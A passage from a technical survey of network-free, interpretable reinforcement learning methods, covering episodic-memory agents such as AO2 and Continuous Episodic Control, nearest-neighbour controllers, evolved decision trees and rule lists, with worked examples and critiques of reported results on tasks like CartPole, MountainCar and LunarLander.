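| Deeper hierarchy | −251 |

The best result came from adding randomness. Random actions usually hurt a finished policy, so the benefit, if it is real, probably came during learning. An agent that always takes the action with the best record in a situation may never try a better one. Occasional random actions make it try alternatives and lead it into situations it would not otherwise store.

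Learning the attention weights did not help, which is a little surprising because the weights can strongly affect which state the agent matches. But changing the weights during training also changes the distances between all the stored states. An action record built up under one set of weights may therefore apply to different situations once the weights change.

The deeper hierarchy had the worst mean but a best score of −112, within the range of the leaderboard entries. That score is more likely the best of several runs or averages, since it can hardly come from a single episode, for the reason given above. If so, a deep tree can represent a good policy for Pendulum, but the agent didn't find one reliably.

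Depth may hurt because every extra level gives AO2's staged search another chance to take the wrong branch and miss the closest state. If the agent took the right branch 90% of the time at each level, it would reach the right part of the memory 81% of the time with two levels and 66% with four.

However, the scores in the table range only from −168 to −251, a difference equal to about eight steps spent hanging straight down. Without error bars, the ranking of the variants could be partly chance. The results don't show that a deeper tree improves the policy. If anything, deeper trees scored worse.

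None of the variants removes the tree, so the claim that hierarchical abstraction makes AO2 work well remains untested. A test could keep the same stored states and action weights but search the entire memory for the closest match. If this flat version scored as well, the tree would be useful only for saving comparisons. *Continuous Episodic Control* (2022) describes an agent with a flat memory of this kind but tests it on other tasks, so its scores can't be compared directly with AO2's.

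### How many situations the memory holds

The finished memory is 680 KB for CartPole and about 4 MB for Pendulum. The number of situations stored in that space depends on how the program saves them.

The tasks supply each number in a state as 4 bytes, so a CartPole state needs 16 bytes. The weights on the two pushes need another 8, and a link to another node perhaps 8 more. At 32 bytes per entry, the memory would hold about 21,000 situations. Most programs use more memory per entry because they also store labels, extra links and other overhead, so the table below includes two larger entry sizes.

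| Assumed bytes per entry | Entries for CartPole | Entries for Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21,250 | 125,000 |
| 200 | 3,400 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 680 | 4,000 |

Even under the most generous assumption, the CartPole memory holds hundreds of entries, while the one-line rule handles the same task by computing one sum and comparing it with zero. At 200 bytes per entry, a person spending ten seconds on each would need more than nine hours to read the CartPole memory and about 56 hours to read the Pendulum memory.

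The agent's memory is six times as large on Pendulum as on CartPole, even though Pendulum has fewer features. This is probably because a CartPole episode ends as soon as the pole tips 12 degrees, so the agent sees only a narrow range of angles. In Pendulum, the rod can start anywhere on the circle and reach high speeds, and the agent has to remember what to do in all of these states. If this is right, the memory would grow quickly on a task like Humanoid, where the agent has hundreds of features and can fall over in many different ways.

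The memory is also larger than the networks it is supposed to improve on. A typical PPO policy network for CartPole, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,610 weights and takes up about 18 KB. AO2's memory for the same task is 37 times that size. But AO2 is much more decomposable than the network, in Lipton's terms, because each stored state describes a cart and a pole in a particular position, whereas a single weight means nothing by itself. A person still can't take in the whole policy.

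Other table-like agents have used smaller tables. *Control with adaptive Q-learning* (Araújo, Figueiredo and Ayala Botto, 2020) tested SPAQL, a network-free agent that divides the possible states and actions into regions and splits the regions it visits often. After training on Pendulum, 20 SPAQL agents averaged about 1,280 regions each, and a modified version averaged about 1,080. These agents usually failed to hold the rod upright, so their policies were also weaker.

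Araújo and colleagues then limited the agents to five torques instead of a continuous range. The average return rose by about 100 points, and they judged the policies easier to interpret. They called SPAQL's tables "clearly interpretable" because the tables map states to actions. This is much the same argument as for AO2, and they didn't test it on readers either.

### What a reader can get from the memory

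AO2 is most readable at the level of a single decision. If the program displays the current state, the stored state it matched and the weights on the actions, a person can see at once why the agent chose its action, which is not possible with a PPO network. For example, the agent might have pushed left because the pole was leaning slightly right and swinging left, and pushing left had worked better in a similar position before.

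Checking the decision takes more work, because a person has to repeat the agent's search to confirm that no other state was closer. If the memory holds 3,400 states and the chosen schema contains a tenth of them, they must calculate 340 distances, with four subtractions each, to check one of the episode's 200 pushes. In practice people would reasonably let the computer do the search and trust the result, but simulatability requires them to work through the policy by hand.

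The display also doesn't show why the action worked, so the reader has to supply the physics. The connection is easier to see with the one-line rule, because the same two quantities determine every push and a person can ask what happens when either changes. To answer that question from AO2's memory, someone has to find the match for the new state as well.

To learn something general from the memory, a person would have to summarise it, for example by plotting the stored CartPole states by angle and angular speed and colouring each by its preferred push. If AO2 has learned to balance the pole well, the two colours should meet roughly along a sloping line, like the one in the one-line rule. The plot would be useful, but it would be a post-hoc explanation, and the same plot could be made from a neural network's choices. It would also leave out the cart's position and velocity, which affect the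 match too, and it could be wrong near the boundary, where the agent's choice is hardest to guess.

Hakimzadeh and colleagues based their claim of interpretability partly on a "behavioural analysis", which relates the agent's parameters to ideas from psychology. This may help a designer remember what each parameter does, but the agent can still build a memory that nobody understands. To support the claim, they would have needed to show people the memory and some unfamiliar states, and measure how often and how quickly those people correctly predicted the agent's action.

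An outsider would struggle to run that experiment now because the paper doesn't link to any code, whereas the code for DAC, SPAQL and the random-guessing study is public. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Even the memory sizes of 680 KB and 4 MB are hard to check because AO2's pseudocode contradicts itself.

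## Continuous Episodic Control: acting by the nearest remembered state

Zhao Yang and colleagues at Leiden University built a network-free agent with a simpler memory than AO2's. The agent, described in *Continuous Episodic Control* (CEC), keeps one flat table of situations, and after training it copies the action stored with the situation closest to its current one. CEC is a form of *episodic control*, in which agents record what they did in past episodes and how well it turned out, and act directly from that record.

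### What the table stores

Each row of CEC's table holds a state, the action the agent took there and a value, which is the discounted return that followed. When an episode ends, the agent works backwards from the last step to compute the values. For each step, it then finds the closest state in the table and compares the distance with a threshold d:

- If the closest state is farther away than d, the agent adds a new row.
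- If the closest state is within d and the new value is higher, the new state, action and value replace the old row.
- If the closest state is within d and the new value is no higher, the agent discards the new step.

Once the table is full, each added row pushes out the row that the agent updated least recently.

Yang and colleagues tested CEC on a version of MountainCar in which the action is a continuous force and the only reward is 100 points at the flag. Suppose γ is 0.99 and d is 0.1. In one episode, the car reaches the flag 120 steps after passing a certain state, so the row for that state has a value of 100 × 0.99¹²⁰ = 29.9. In a later episode, the car passes near that state, pushes harder and needs only 80 more steps, for a value of 100 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 44.8.

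| | Position | Velocity | Force | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old row | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 29.9 |
| New step | −0.47 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 44.8 |

The straight-line distance between the two states is √(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.03. This is less than d, and the new value is higher, so the new step replaces the old row.

The old state disappears along with its action, which can leave a gap in the table. A car at position −0.59 with velocity 0.02 was 0.09 from the old row but is 0.12 from the new one. If no other row is close, the agent will add one the next time it reaches that state.

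CEC is as sensitive to units as AO2's matching rule is. At the bottom of the valley, two cars rolling in opposite directions at 0.04 are 0.08 apart. With d = 0.1, they would share a row, although they need opposite pushes. Rescaling the velocity would separate them.

### From stored rows to an action

During training, the agent finds the k closest rows (five in most of the experiments) and ignores any that are too far away. It then picks one of the remaining rows with probability proportional to exp(v/τ), where v is the row's value. This rule is called a *softmax*, and a lower temperature τ makes the agent favour high values more strongly. If two rows have values of 0.8 and 0.6, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 55% of the time at τ = 1. Sometimes it adds random noise to the chosen action, which lets it try actions that no row contains.

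During evaluation, the agent turns off all this randomness and copies the action of the closest row, no longer considering the values. If the closest row has a value of 0.2 and a slightly more distant one has 0.9, the agent still copies the first. The values affect its behavior only because they determined which rows were kept during training.

When the only reward comes at the end of the task, the memory gives no guidance until the agent first succeeds. Every value is zero before then, and a new zero never replaces an old one, so the memory keeps the first action the agent tried in each region. The agent can find a better action only by chance.

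### Earlier agents that act from memory

CEC builds on an agent that played Atari games, described in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016). That agent was inspired by the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory of particular events. For each state and action, it stores the highest return it has obtained. In a state it has seen before, it takes the action with the highest stored return. In a new state, it estimates each action's value by averaging the stored returns from the k closest states where it took that action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

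This requires a separate memory for every action, so it works only when the agent has a fixed list of actions. CEC avoids this restriction by storing one action per row and copying it.

Blundell and colleagues compressed each screen image to 64 numbers using either a random projection, which replaces the pixels with randomly weighted sums of them, or a trained neural network. Only the random projection version is network-free. On the Atari games, the two versions scored about the same except in Frostbite, where the neural network version did worse.

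The agent initially learned faster than deep reinforcement learning agents on all five Atari games tested, but some of those agents eventually overtook it on Q\*bert and River Raid. The games suited this kind of memory unusually well because they were deterministic and started from one of only 30 states, so the agent often returned to exactly the same state. About 60% of its lookups in Q\*bert and 50% in Ms. Pac-Man were exact matches. Part of its success therefore came from repeating what had worked, without having to judge which states were similar.

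Three-dimensional mazes were a better test of that judgement, because fewer than 0.1% of lookups were exact matches. In the hardest maze, the agent had to follow coloured signs to an apple. It learned to score above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never averaged above zero. In the simplest maze, A3C eventually overtook the agent by finding a more efficient way to collect apples.

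*Neural Episodic Control* (2017) describes a successor that learns to represent states with a neural network. According to Yang and colleagues, it performed better than the 2016 agent, but it needs the network whenever it acts.

In 2018, Elman Mansimov and Kyunghyun Cho proposed a nearest-neighbour policy for continuous control that replays stored trajectories. Yang and colleagues describe CEC as the first method to choose continuous actions from episodic memory. Whether that is right depends on whether episodic memory must include a value for each action or can simply be a store of trajectories.

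### CEC's results

Yang and colleagues compared CEC with SAC and with EMAC, which uses an episodic memory to help train its neural networks. They ran every experiment five times. In four of the tasks, the agent navigates to a goal and receives a reward only when it arrives. In the fifth, FetchReach, it moves a robot arm to a target point.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | CEC against SAC and EMAC |
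|---|---|---|---|
| PointUMaze | 4 | 2 | learned faster |
| Point4Rooms | 4 | 2 | learned faster |
| Safexp-PointGoal | 24 | 2 | learned faster |
| Safexp-CarGoal | 36 | 2 | learned faster |
| FetchReach | 13 | 4 | smaller lead |

These are good results for an agent without a neural network, especially on the tasks with 24 and 36 numbers in the state. However, the navigation tasks suit an agent that relies on memory, because the start and the goal moved only slightly between episodes, so a route that worked once stayed nearly right. The comparison is also mostly about learning speed. SAC solved PointUMaze too but took longer, and Yang and colleagues accept that deep reinforcement learning may do better in the long run.

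The paper attributes the smaller lead on FetchReach to the task's lack of bottlenecks, such as the narrow passages in a maze. The lead may also be smaller because the target moves to a random position in every episode. A remembered reach helps only when the new target is close to the old one, so the agent needs many successes before its memory covers the possible targets.

### Why one success is enough to start from

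Suppose an agent wanders through a maze and happens to reach the goal after 50 steps, earning a reward of 1. CEC works backwards from the goal and stores a value for every step on the route, from 1 for the last step to 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61 for the first. In the next episode, any of these stored steps can guide the agent when it comes near the route, so it may have to get through a narrow doorway by luck only once.

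SAC also stores its experience and can learn from the same success more than once, but, as in DQN, information about the reward passes back from state to state over many updates. Each update adjusts weights that also affect its estimates for other states. If SAC has stored 50,000 steps and draws 256 at random for each update, it draws the step that earned the reward only about once every 195 updates.

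The advantage shrinks when rewards are frequent. In Pendulum, for example, a neural network gets useful information from every step, so remembering a rare success matters less.

The first route CEC finds may also be a poor one. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with a toy task in which the agent grows a tree to a target height, adding up to 0.1 at each step. The best policy is to add 0.1 every time. Early in training, CEC reached the target but sometimes cut the tree along the way. Its actions moved close to 0.1 only later, as better episodes replaced the older rows.

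### When the best return was luck

Keeping only the best return makes sense if the environment is deterministic, because a low return often means the agent made a mistake later in the episode, while the highest return shows what is possible from that state. In a random environment, the highest return may be due to luck.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 3. The gamble gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1.

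| Action | Average return | Best return after one win |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble | 1 | 10 |

After 20 gambles, the agent has an 88% chance of having won at least once. Once it has won, the 2016 agent remembers the gamble as worth 10 and keeps choosing it, because later losses never lower that value. In CEC, the winning gamble replaces the safe action's row, and a return of 3 is too low to replace it in turn. Both agents end up earning 1 on average, while an agent that averaged its returns would learn to choose the safe action and earn 3.

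Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that their rule is strongly risk-seeking in random environments. They tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but this performed worse in preliminary experiments. Yang and colleagues also acknowledged that CEC cannot learn the best solution in random environments.

The record can mislead a reader as well. A row showing that the gamble earned 10 is accurate, but the table omits the losses.

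### How the number of features affects memory

A memory of situations also becomes harder to fill as the state gains features. If a designer divides the range of each feature into equal intervals and wants one stored case for every combination, each added feature multiplies the number of cases needed. CartPole has 4 features, while HalfCheetah and Walker2d have 17.

| Intervals per feature | Cells with 4 features | Cells with 17 features |
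|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | about 129 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10¹⁷ |

At 100 bytes per case, the 10,000 cells take up 1 MB. The 10¹⁷ cells would take up 10 million terabytes, and the agent would also have to visit each one.

Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, worked out how much experience a related method needs. Their algorithm uses a set of reference states chosen so that every possible state is within a distance h of one of them. Whenever the agent passes near a reference state, the algorithm calculates r + γ max Q(s′, a′), as DQN does, but estimates the values at s′ from nearby reference states instead of a neural network. It averages these results, so the effect of a single lucky outcome fades with more experience.

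Shah and Xie proved that if the agent explores at random, the algorithm estimates every action's value to within ε after a number of steps that grows roughly as

1/ε^(d+3)

where d is now the number of features. The main reason for the exponent is that a smaller error requires the reference states to be closer together, and the number needed to cover the space grows as (1/h)^d. The proof assumes a bounded state space, a fixed list of actions, and rewards and dynamics that change smoothly with the state. It also assumes that random exploration reaches every part of the space reasonably quickly.

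Halving the error takes about 2⁷ = 128 times as many steps with 4 features, and 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many with 17.

A better algorithm can improve this only slightly. Shah and Xie's method discards its samples after each round of updates. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) presents a method that reuses them, which reduces the exponent to d + 2. Shah and Xie had already proved that no algorithm can do better on every problem of this kind, so halving the error with 17 features can still require about 500,000 times as many steps.

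This limit applies to neural networks too, yet they learn to control HalfCheetah with far less experience than the formula suggests. The limit describes the worst case, and real tasks usually have regularities algorithms can exploit. It also concerns accurate values for every state, while a good policy may need them only for the states it visits. Similarly, CEC could handle 36 features because its episodes began and ended in similar places, so it needed rows only near a few good routes. A walking robot pushed off balance could end up in almost any state, and its memory might contain nothing similar.

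### What a precedent explains

CEC explains a decision by pointing to a similar past case. In the MountainCar example, the program could show that the current state resembles one at position −0.47 with velocity 0.03, where a force of 0.9 was followed by a return of 44.8. Since the flag is worth 100 points and γ is 0.99, a reader can work out that the car reached the flag 80 steps later.

The row determined the action, but it shows only that the car succeeded after the push. The push may have been a mistake that later actions corrected. The agent also may not repeat the rest of that episode, because later episodes may have replaced the rows that recorded it.

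CEC gives less information about alternatives than Blundell and colleagues' 2016 agent. That agent stores a value for each action, so a reader can compare the best return after moving left with the best return after moving right. A row in CEC contains only the winning action, so the reader cannot tell whether the agent ever tried the other direction.

As with AO2, the reader has to work out any general rule from the stored cases. In the tree-growing task, a reader might notice that most stored actions are close to 0.1 and infer the rule "always grow as fast as possible". With 36 features and thousands of rows, such a pattern would be hard to find, and it can be hard even to compute which features made one row the closest.

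On CarGoal and FetchReach, CEC used a random projection to reduce the computation needed for its search, and this weakens even the explanation by precedent. On FetchReach, a single number in the projected state might combine the gripper's position, its speed and the target's location. A reader can't recognise a situation from such numbers. If the program also kept the original states, the precedent would be readable again, but the reader would still struggle to tell why the agent judged the two states similar.

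### Precedents from a record of past decisions

Precedents are especially useful when people have to justify a decision, as in medicine. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases that learns only from a record of earlier decisions and their outcomes.

The method first trains a neural network to convert a situation, its history and a possible action into a short list of numbers from which it can predict the outcome. To choose an action, it considers many possible actions, 100 in most of the experiments. For each one, it finds a small set of past cases whose lists have a weighted average that matches the action's list, and it predicts the outcome by averaging their outcomes with the same weights. If three cases had outcomes of 10, 8 and 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction would be 8.6. The method rejects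 actions that the past cases don't support well and takes the remaining action with the best prediction.

Sun and colleagues tested it on a harder version of Pendulum in which the dynamics varied. The scores below come from training on 100,000 recorded steps, and higher is better. The reward differs from the usual task's, so these scores can't be compared with AO2's.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
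| Sun and colleagues' method | −1.39 |
| Model-based planning | −1.5 |
| Deep reinforcement learning without a model | −4.1 |
| Single nearest neighbour | −557.07 |
| Several nearest neighbours | −849.45 |

The plain nearest-neighbour methods failed badly, so remembering cases was not enough on this task. Much of the new method's advantage probably came from learning its measure of similarity and rejecting poorly supported actions. When Sun and colleagues removed the rejection step, the method's score with more training data fell from −1.25 to −853.29.

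In a maze experiment, the data came from four experts, none of whom had travelled all the way from the agent's start to its goal. The method combined parts of their routes, and the researchers could see whose examples it relied on at each point. They could also change the agent's behaviour by editing the data. When they added copies of one expert's trajectories, the agent chose that expert's route more often and still usually reached the goal.

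The method also imitated doctors' decisions about oxygen therapy, using records of more than 6,000 hospital patients. It was about as accurate as a neural network trained to copy the same decisions.

The method uses the listed cases and weights to choose the action, so these precedents are more than a post-hoc explanation. But it still needs the neural network to act. A doctor can read the earlier patients' records and disagree with the comparison, but can't easily find out why the network represents those patients as similar.

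### A nearest-neighbour controller with guarantees

*Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (Castellano, Pan and Mallada, 2025) describes a controller that uses no neural network and doesn't rely on lucky experience. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead before each action, which can be too slow for a fast-moving machine. The paper's controller solves many of these planning problems in advance and stores each state with its best action and the total cost from that state onward. It needs a model of the system from the start, so it doesn't learn by trial and error as CEC does.

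To act, the controller gives each stored case the score

stored cost + λ × distance from the current state

and copies the action with the lowest score. Suppose one case is 0.1 away with a cost of 12 and another is 0.3 away with a cost of 8. At λ = 10, their scores are 13 and 11, so the controller copies the more distant case. At λ = 50, the scores are 17 and 23, and it copies the closer one. CEC would copy the closer case either way.

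If the best possible cost changes gradually from state to state and λ is large enough, each score is an upper bound on that cost. Castellano and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, the controller's cost never exceeds the lowest score. The stored plans also keep a small margin from the system's limits, so copying an action can't take the system outside them if every state is close enough to a stored one.

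The proof requires γ × L < 1, where L bounds the factor by which the gap between two nearby states can grow in one step under the same action. With γ = 0.99, the gap can grow by only about 1% per step, and nearby states of an upright pendulum can easily separate faster than that.

In tests, the controller was 100 to 1,000 times faster than standard MPC and performed only slightly worse, but all the systems had just two state features. One of the algorithms for building the memory checks the state space cell by cell and divides any cell that fails into 3ⁿ smaller ones, where n is the number of features. Each failed cell becomes 9 cells with two features, but about 129 million for a system the size of HalfCheetah.

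## Decision trees and rules found by evolution

A decision tree doesn't need to store individual states, as a memory like CEC's does, because one test can determine the action for a whole region of states. In CartPole, the test θ < 0.022 divides all possible states into two groups, including states the agent has never visited. Good tests are hard to find because moving a threshold slightly often leaves the score exactly the same, which gives no indication of which way to move it. Evolutionary search avoids this problem by trying many trees, keeping the better ones and changing them at random.

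*Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) describes a method that builds decision trees in two nested loops. The outer loop evolves the tree's tests, and the inner loop uses Q-learning to find an action for each leaf. Q-learning uses the same update as DQN but keeps its estimates in a table instead of a neural network.

### From a list of integers to a tree

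The outer loop uses *grammatical evolution*. Each candidate tree starts as a list of integers, and a grammar (a set of rules for building valid trees) determines how to read it. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the program divides the next integer by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one, counting from zero. Suppose a list for CartPole begins 14, 6, 44, 8, 3:

- 14 picks one of the four features. The remainder is 2, which is the pole's angle.
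- 6 picks "less than" or "greater than". The remainder is 0, which is "less than".
- 44 picks the threshold. The options for the angle start at −0.418 and rise in steps of 0.01, so number 44 is 0.022.
- 8 picks a leaf or another test for states that pass. The remainder is 0, which is a leaf.
- 3 makes the same choice for states that fail. The remainder is 1, so another test follows, and the next integers define it.

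To produce new trees, the program changes each integer with a probability of 5% or 10% and, on some tasks, also combines parts of two lists. A small change can have a large effect. If the 8 becomes a 9, the leaf turns into a test, which changes the role of every later integer.

### Learning the action at each leaf

A leaf has no fixed action. It stores a value for each action, and all the states that reach the leaf share these values. After each step, the agent updates the value of the action it took:

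Q(leaf, a) ← (1 − α) Q(leaf, a) + α (r + γ max Q(next leaf, a′))

The learning rate α controls how much each step changes the value. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random. The tree's fitness, which determines whether it survives, is its average return over these learning episodes.

Suppose a CartPole tree has the single test θ̇ < 0, and its two leaves start with these random values:

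| Leaf | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (θ̇ < 0) | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B (otherwise) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the state U = (0, 0.1, 0.05, −0.2) from the earlier examples, θ̇ is negative, so the agent uses leaf A and pushes left. The push raises the pole's angular speed by about 0.3, to 0.1, and the next state reaches leaf B, where the best value is 0.50. With γ = 0.99 and the paper's learning rate of 0.001, the new value for pushing left at leaf A is

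0.999 × 0.30 + 0.001 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 0.3012

This is a tiny change, and a CartPole tree learns for only ten episodes, or at most 5,000 steps. Nearly every update also raises the value of the action just taken, which usually had the highest value already. The random starting values therefore largely decide the actions. A two-leaf tree has a one-in-four chance of starting with the right pair of actions, and evolution keeps the trees that do. Custode and Iacca chose ten episodes to exploit this randomness. On LunarLander, they started every value at zero and let each tree learn for up to 1,000 episodes, so Q-learning has to find the actions there.

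In MountainCar, updates to the leaves' action values can ruin a good tree. The agent loses a point at every step, so the value of the action a leaf is using tends to fall until another action has a higher value. Two evolved trees scored −200 in testing because a leaf had switched actions late in training. When Custode and Iacca reversed the switch, the trees scored −112.62 and −107.5.

### Results on three tasks

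The paper compares *orthogonal* trees, which test one feature at a time, with *oblique* trees, which test a weighted sum of features. The one-line CartPole rule is an oblique tree with a single test. Custode and Iacca ran each version ten times and then repeated the experiment with evolution choosing the actions as well as the tests.

| Task and tree type | Runs that solved the task | Runs that solved it without Q-learning | Best average return | Tests in that tree |
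|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1, orthogonal | 10 | 5 | 500 | 2 |
| CartPole-v1, oblique | 9 | 10 | 500 | 1 |
| MountainCar, orthogonal | 7 | 5 | −101.72 | 6 |
| MountainCar, oblique | 4 | 8 | −106.02 | 2 |
| LunarLander, oblique | 10 | 6 | 272.14 | 4 |

Orthogonal trees are missing from the LunarLander results because Custode and Iacca found no settings that gave satisfactory ones.

Q-learning made a statistically significant difference only for orthogonal trees on CartPole and oblique trees on LunarLander. The LunarLander result fits the method's design, since Q-learning has time to work there. The CartPole result is harder to explain if the starting values mostly decide the actions. Random actions during training may help. The agent takes them on 5% of steps, or about 25 times in a full episode, so a tree gets a perfect training score only if it can recover from bad pushes. Trees with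 fixed actions were trained without these random actions. They all scored 500 in training, but one averaged only 418 in testing.

A policy with a perfect CartPole score can still fail in longer episodes. When Custode and Iacca extended the episodes to 10,000 steps, eight of the ten oblique trees still got perfect scores, and the worst averaged about 9,200. The orthogonal trees averaged between 689 and 5,846. The best orthogonal tree pushes left if θ̇ < 0.074 and θ < 0.022, and right otherwise. It ignores the cart's position and velocity, so it does nothing to stop the cart from drifting towards the edge of the track.

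### The comparison with deep reinforcement learning

On LunarLander, the best evolved tree scored 272.14, and the ten runs averaged 246.05. Custode and Iacca compared these scores with published results and with scores from public code repositories. The highest score in the comparison was 278.23, from a DQN agent. The trees beat most of the others, but six of the twelve repository scores lie between 200 and 202, just above the threshold for solving the task. The programmers probably stopped training once their agents reached it, so these six scores don't show how well the networks could have done.

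The MountainCar scores are closer together. The best tree averaged −101.72, Xiao's short formula −102.61 and the best neural network −104.58. The tree came from the best of ten runs, so its lead counts as a tie at most.

To compare readability, Custode and Iacca adapted a formula, M, that other researchers had developed to estimate how hard a mathematical expression is to read. A lower M means easier reading. The best LunarLander tree has an M of 118.9, compared with 518,153 for the DQN agent that scored 278.23. The gap is so large that the tree would probably also be more readable by other measures.

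M is less useful for comparing small policies. Each test in an orthogonal tree adds 17.8 to M, while the single test in an oblique CartPole tree, with four weights and a threshold, has an M of 24.1. That is only about a third higher, but most readers would probably find a weighted sum of four quantities more than a third harder to understand than "the angle is below 0.022". In the MountainCar comparison, the tree with the lowest M, 0, always takes the same action and never reaches the flag.

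### Reading an evolved tree

This is the best orthogonal tree for MountainCar, where x is the car's position and v its velocity:

- v < 0?
  - Yes: x > −0.9?
    - Yes: accelerate left
    - No: accelerate right
  - No: x > −0.3?
    - Yes: accelerate right
    - No: v < 0.035?
      - No: accelerate right
      - Yes: x > −0.45?
        - No: accelerate right
        - Yes: x < −0.4?
          - Yes: accelerate right
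          - No: accelerate left

Custode and Iacca pointed out that the agent accelerates left in only two cases. In the first, the car is already moving left and isn't close to the left edge, so it climbs higher and gains more energy for the return. In the second, it is moving right near the bottom of the valley but too slowly to reach the flag, so it turns back.

This explains the strategy, and a reader can check it against the tree in a minute or two. The reader may also notice that the test x > −0.45 is redundant, because without it the agent would still accelerate right at every position below −0.4.

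Oblique trees take more work. The best one for CartPole pushes right if

0.274x + 0.543v + 0.904θ + 0.559θ̇ > 0.169

where x and v now describe the cart. When the cart and pole are at rest and upright, only x matters, and the two sides are equal at x = 0.169/0.274 ≈ 0.62. Custode and Iacca confirmed by experiment that the threshold determines where the cart settles. If the cart is too far right, the rule pushes it further right, which looks like a mistake. But the push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to catch it.

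For LunarLander, the best tree has four tests with eight weights each. To explain it, Custode and Iacca rearranged the sums, dropped terms that were small on average and checked by experiment that these mattered little. They reduced one eight-term test to a comparison between the craft's angular speed and a multiple of its horizontal speed. The result is easy to understand, but it describes an approximation of the policy, which makes it a post-hoc explanation even though the policy itself is a small tree.

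### BASIL and its short lists of rules

A list of rules is simpler than a tree because a person can read it from top to bottom and stop at the first rule that applies. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolved such lists without a neural network. Each rule combines one or more threshold tests with an action, and a fallback action covers every state that matches no rule. A policy's fitness is

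average return − λ × number of threshold tests

so a larger λ favours shorter lists. Evolution works on 200 policies at a time and tries each one for five episodes per generation. BASIL also keeps an archive with the best policy for each combination of list length and average threshold. The archive preserves unusual policies that might lead to something better. Ferigo, Custode and Iacca (2023), in *Quality–diversity optimization of decision trees for interpretable reinforcement learning*, had already found that archives of this kind could make evolved trees improve significantly faster on two Gym tasks.

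Shahnazari and colleagues compared BASIL with a DQN agent that they trained themselves:

| Task | BASIL | DQN | BASIL training time | DQN training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 500 | 500 | under 4 s | 63.4 s |
| MountainCar | −88.7 | −108.2 | under 40 s | 184.1 s |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | under 90 s | 508.6 s |

The BASIL scores come from single runs that the paper calls typical, with no figures for the spread between runs.

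The CartPole policy has one rule, which pushes right if θ > −0.02 and θ̇ > −0.30, and left otherwise. This is close to a mirror image of Custode and Iacca's two-test tree. Like that tree, it ignores the cart's position and velocity, so it might also fail in longer episodes.

The MountainCar list has five rules and seven tests, but nearly all of them are unnecessary because the list amounts to "accelerate right if the car is moving right, otherwise accelerate left". The first rule accelerates right if v > 0. When the car is stationary or moving left, the remaining rules accelerate left in every state the car can realistically reach.

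With the policy in this form, the score of −88.7 looks too good. Episodes start with the car at rest between x = −0.6 and x = −0.4. The task's equations of motion imply that the policy needs roughly 90 steps from −0.4 but about 150 from −0.6, where the car must swing back and forth one more time. An average of −88.7 is plausible only if the test episodes happened to start near −0.4. Such luck is likely when many policies are tested on five episodes each and the best one is chosen. Averaged over all starting positions, the policy would probably score below the −110 threshold.

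The Acrobot list shrinks even more. Its first rule never applies because it requires the sine of the second joint's angle to be below −4, which is impossible. Its third rule gives the same action as the fallback. The remaining rule applies positive torque if the second joint's angular speed is above 0 and the first joint's is below 0.5, and the fallback applies negative torque otherwise.

Two of the three Acrobot rules have no effect. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless gave a reasonable-sounding explanation of all three as distinct behaviours, including one that steadies the arm near its target. Short rules make such errors easy to find, but people can still make them. The penalty on length was too weak, or the search too short, to remove the useless tests.

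### Rules that add up

Rules can also be found without evolution or a neural network. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each action its own set of rules, usually ten. Every rule that matches the current state adds its weight to its action's estimated value, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

The training resembles DQN's, but the agent uses no neural network. Rules produce all the estimates, including those from the slowly updated copy that DQN users call the target network. The method fits the rules by *gradient boosting*, which adds one rule at a time to reduce the remaining error. Later updates remove the rule with the smallest weight, search for a better one and recalculate all the weights.

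These are some of the average returns over ten runs:

| Task | Rule ensemble | Q-learning with a table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 | −150.4 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 | −64.14 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 grid | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 | −91.58 |

None of the agents came near the MountainCar threshold of −110, so matching DQN there means little. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers in a small grid, the rule ensemble did much worse than DQN. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed number of rules. An ordinary table did best because the task is small enough to list every state.

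The rules are easy to read one at a time but harder to combine. In Blackjack, one rule adds 0.349 to the value of sticking if the player has at least 20. Another subtracts 0.538 if the dealer shows at least 9 and the player has no more than 20. Both apply to a hand of 20 against a 9, for a subtotal of −0.189. To work out what the agent will do, the reader has to add the other matching rules, then do the same for taking another card. In BASIL's lists, by contrast, the first matching rule determines the action.

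### A test in supply chains

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025) applied Custode and Iacca's method to two simulated business problems. They gave each search algorithm 5,000 simulations and averaged the results of ten runs.

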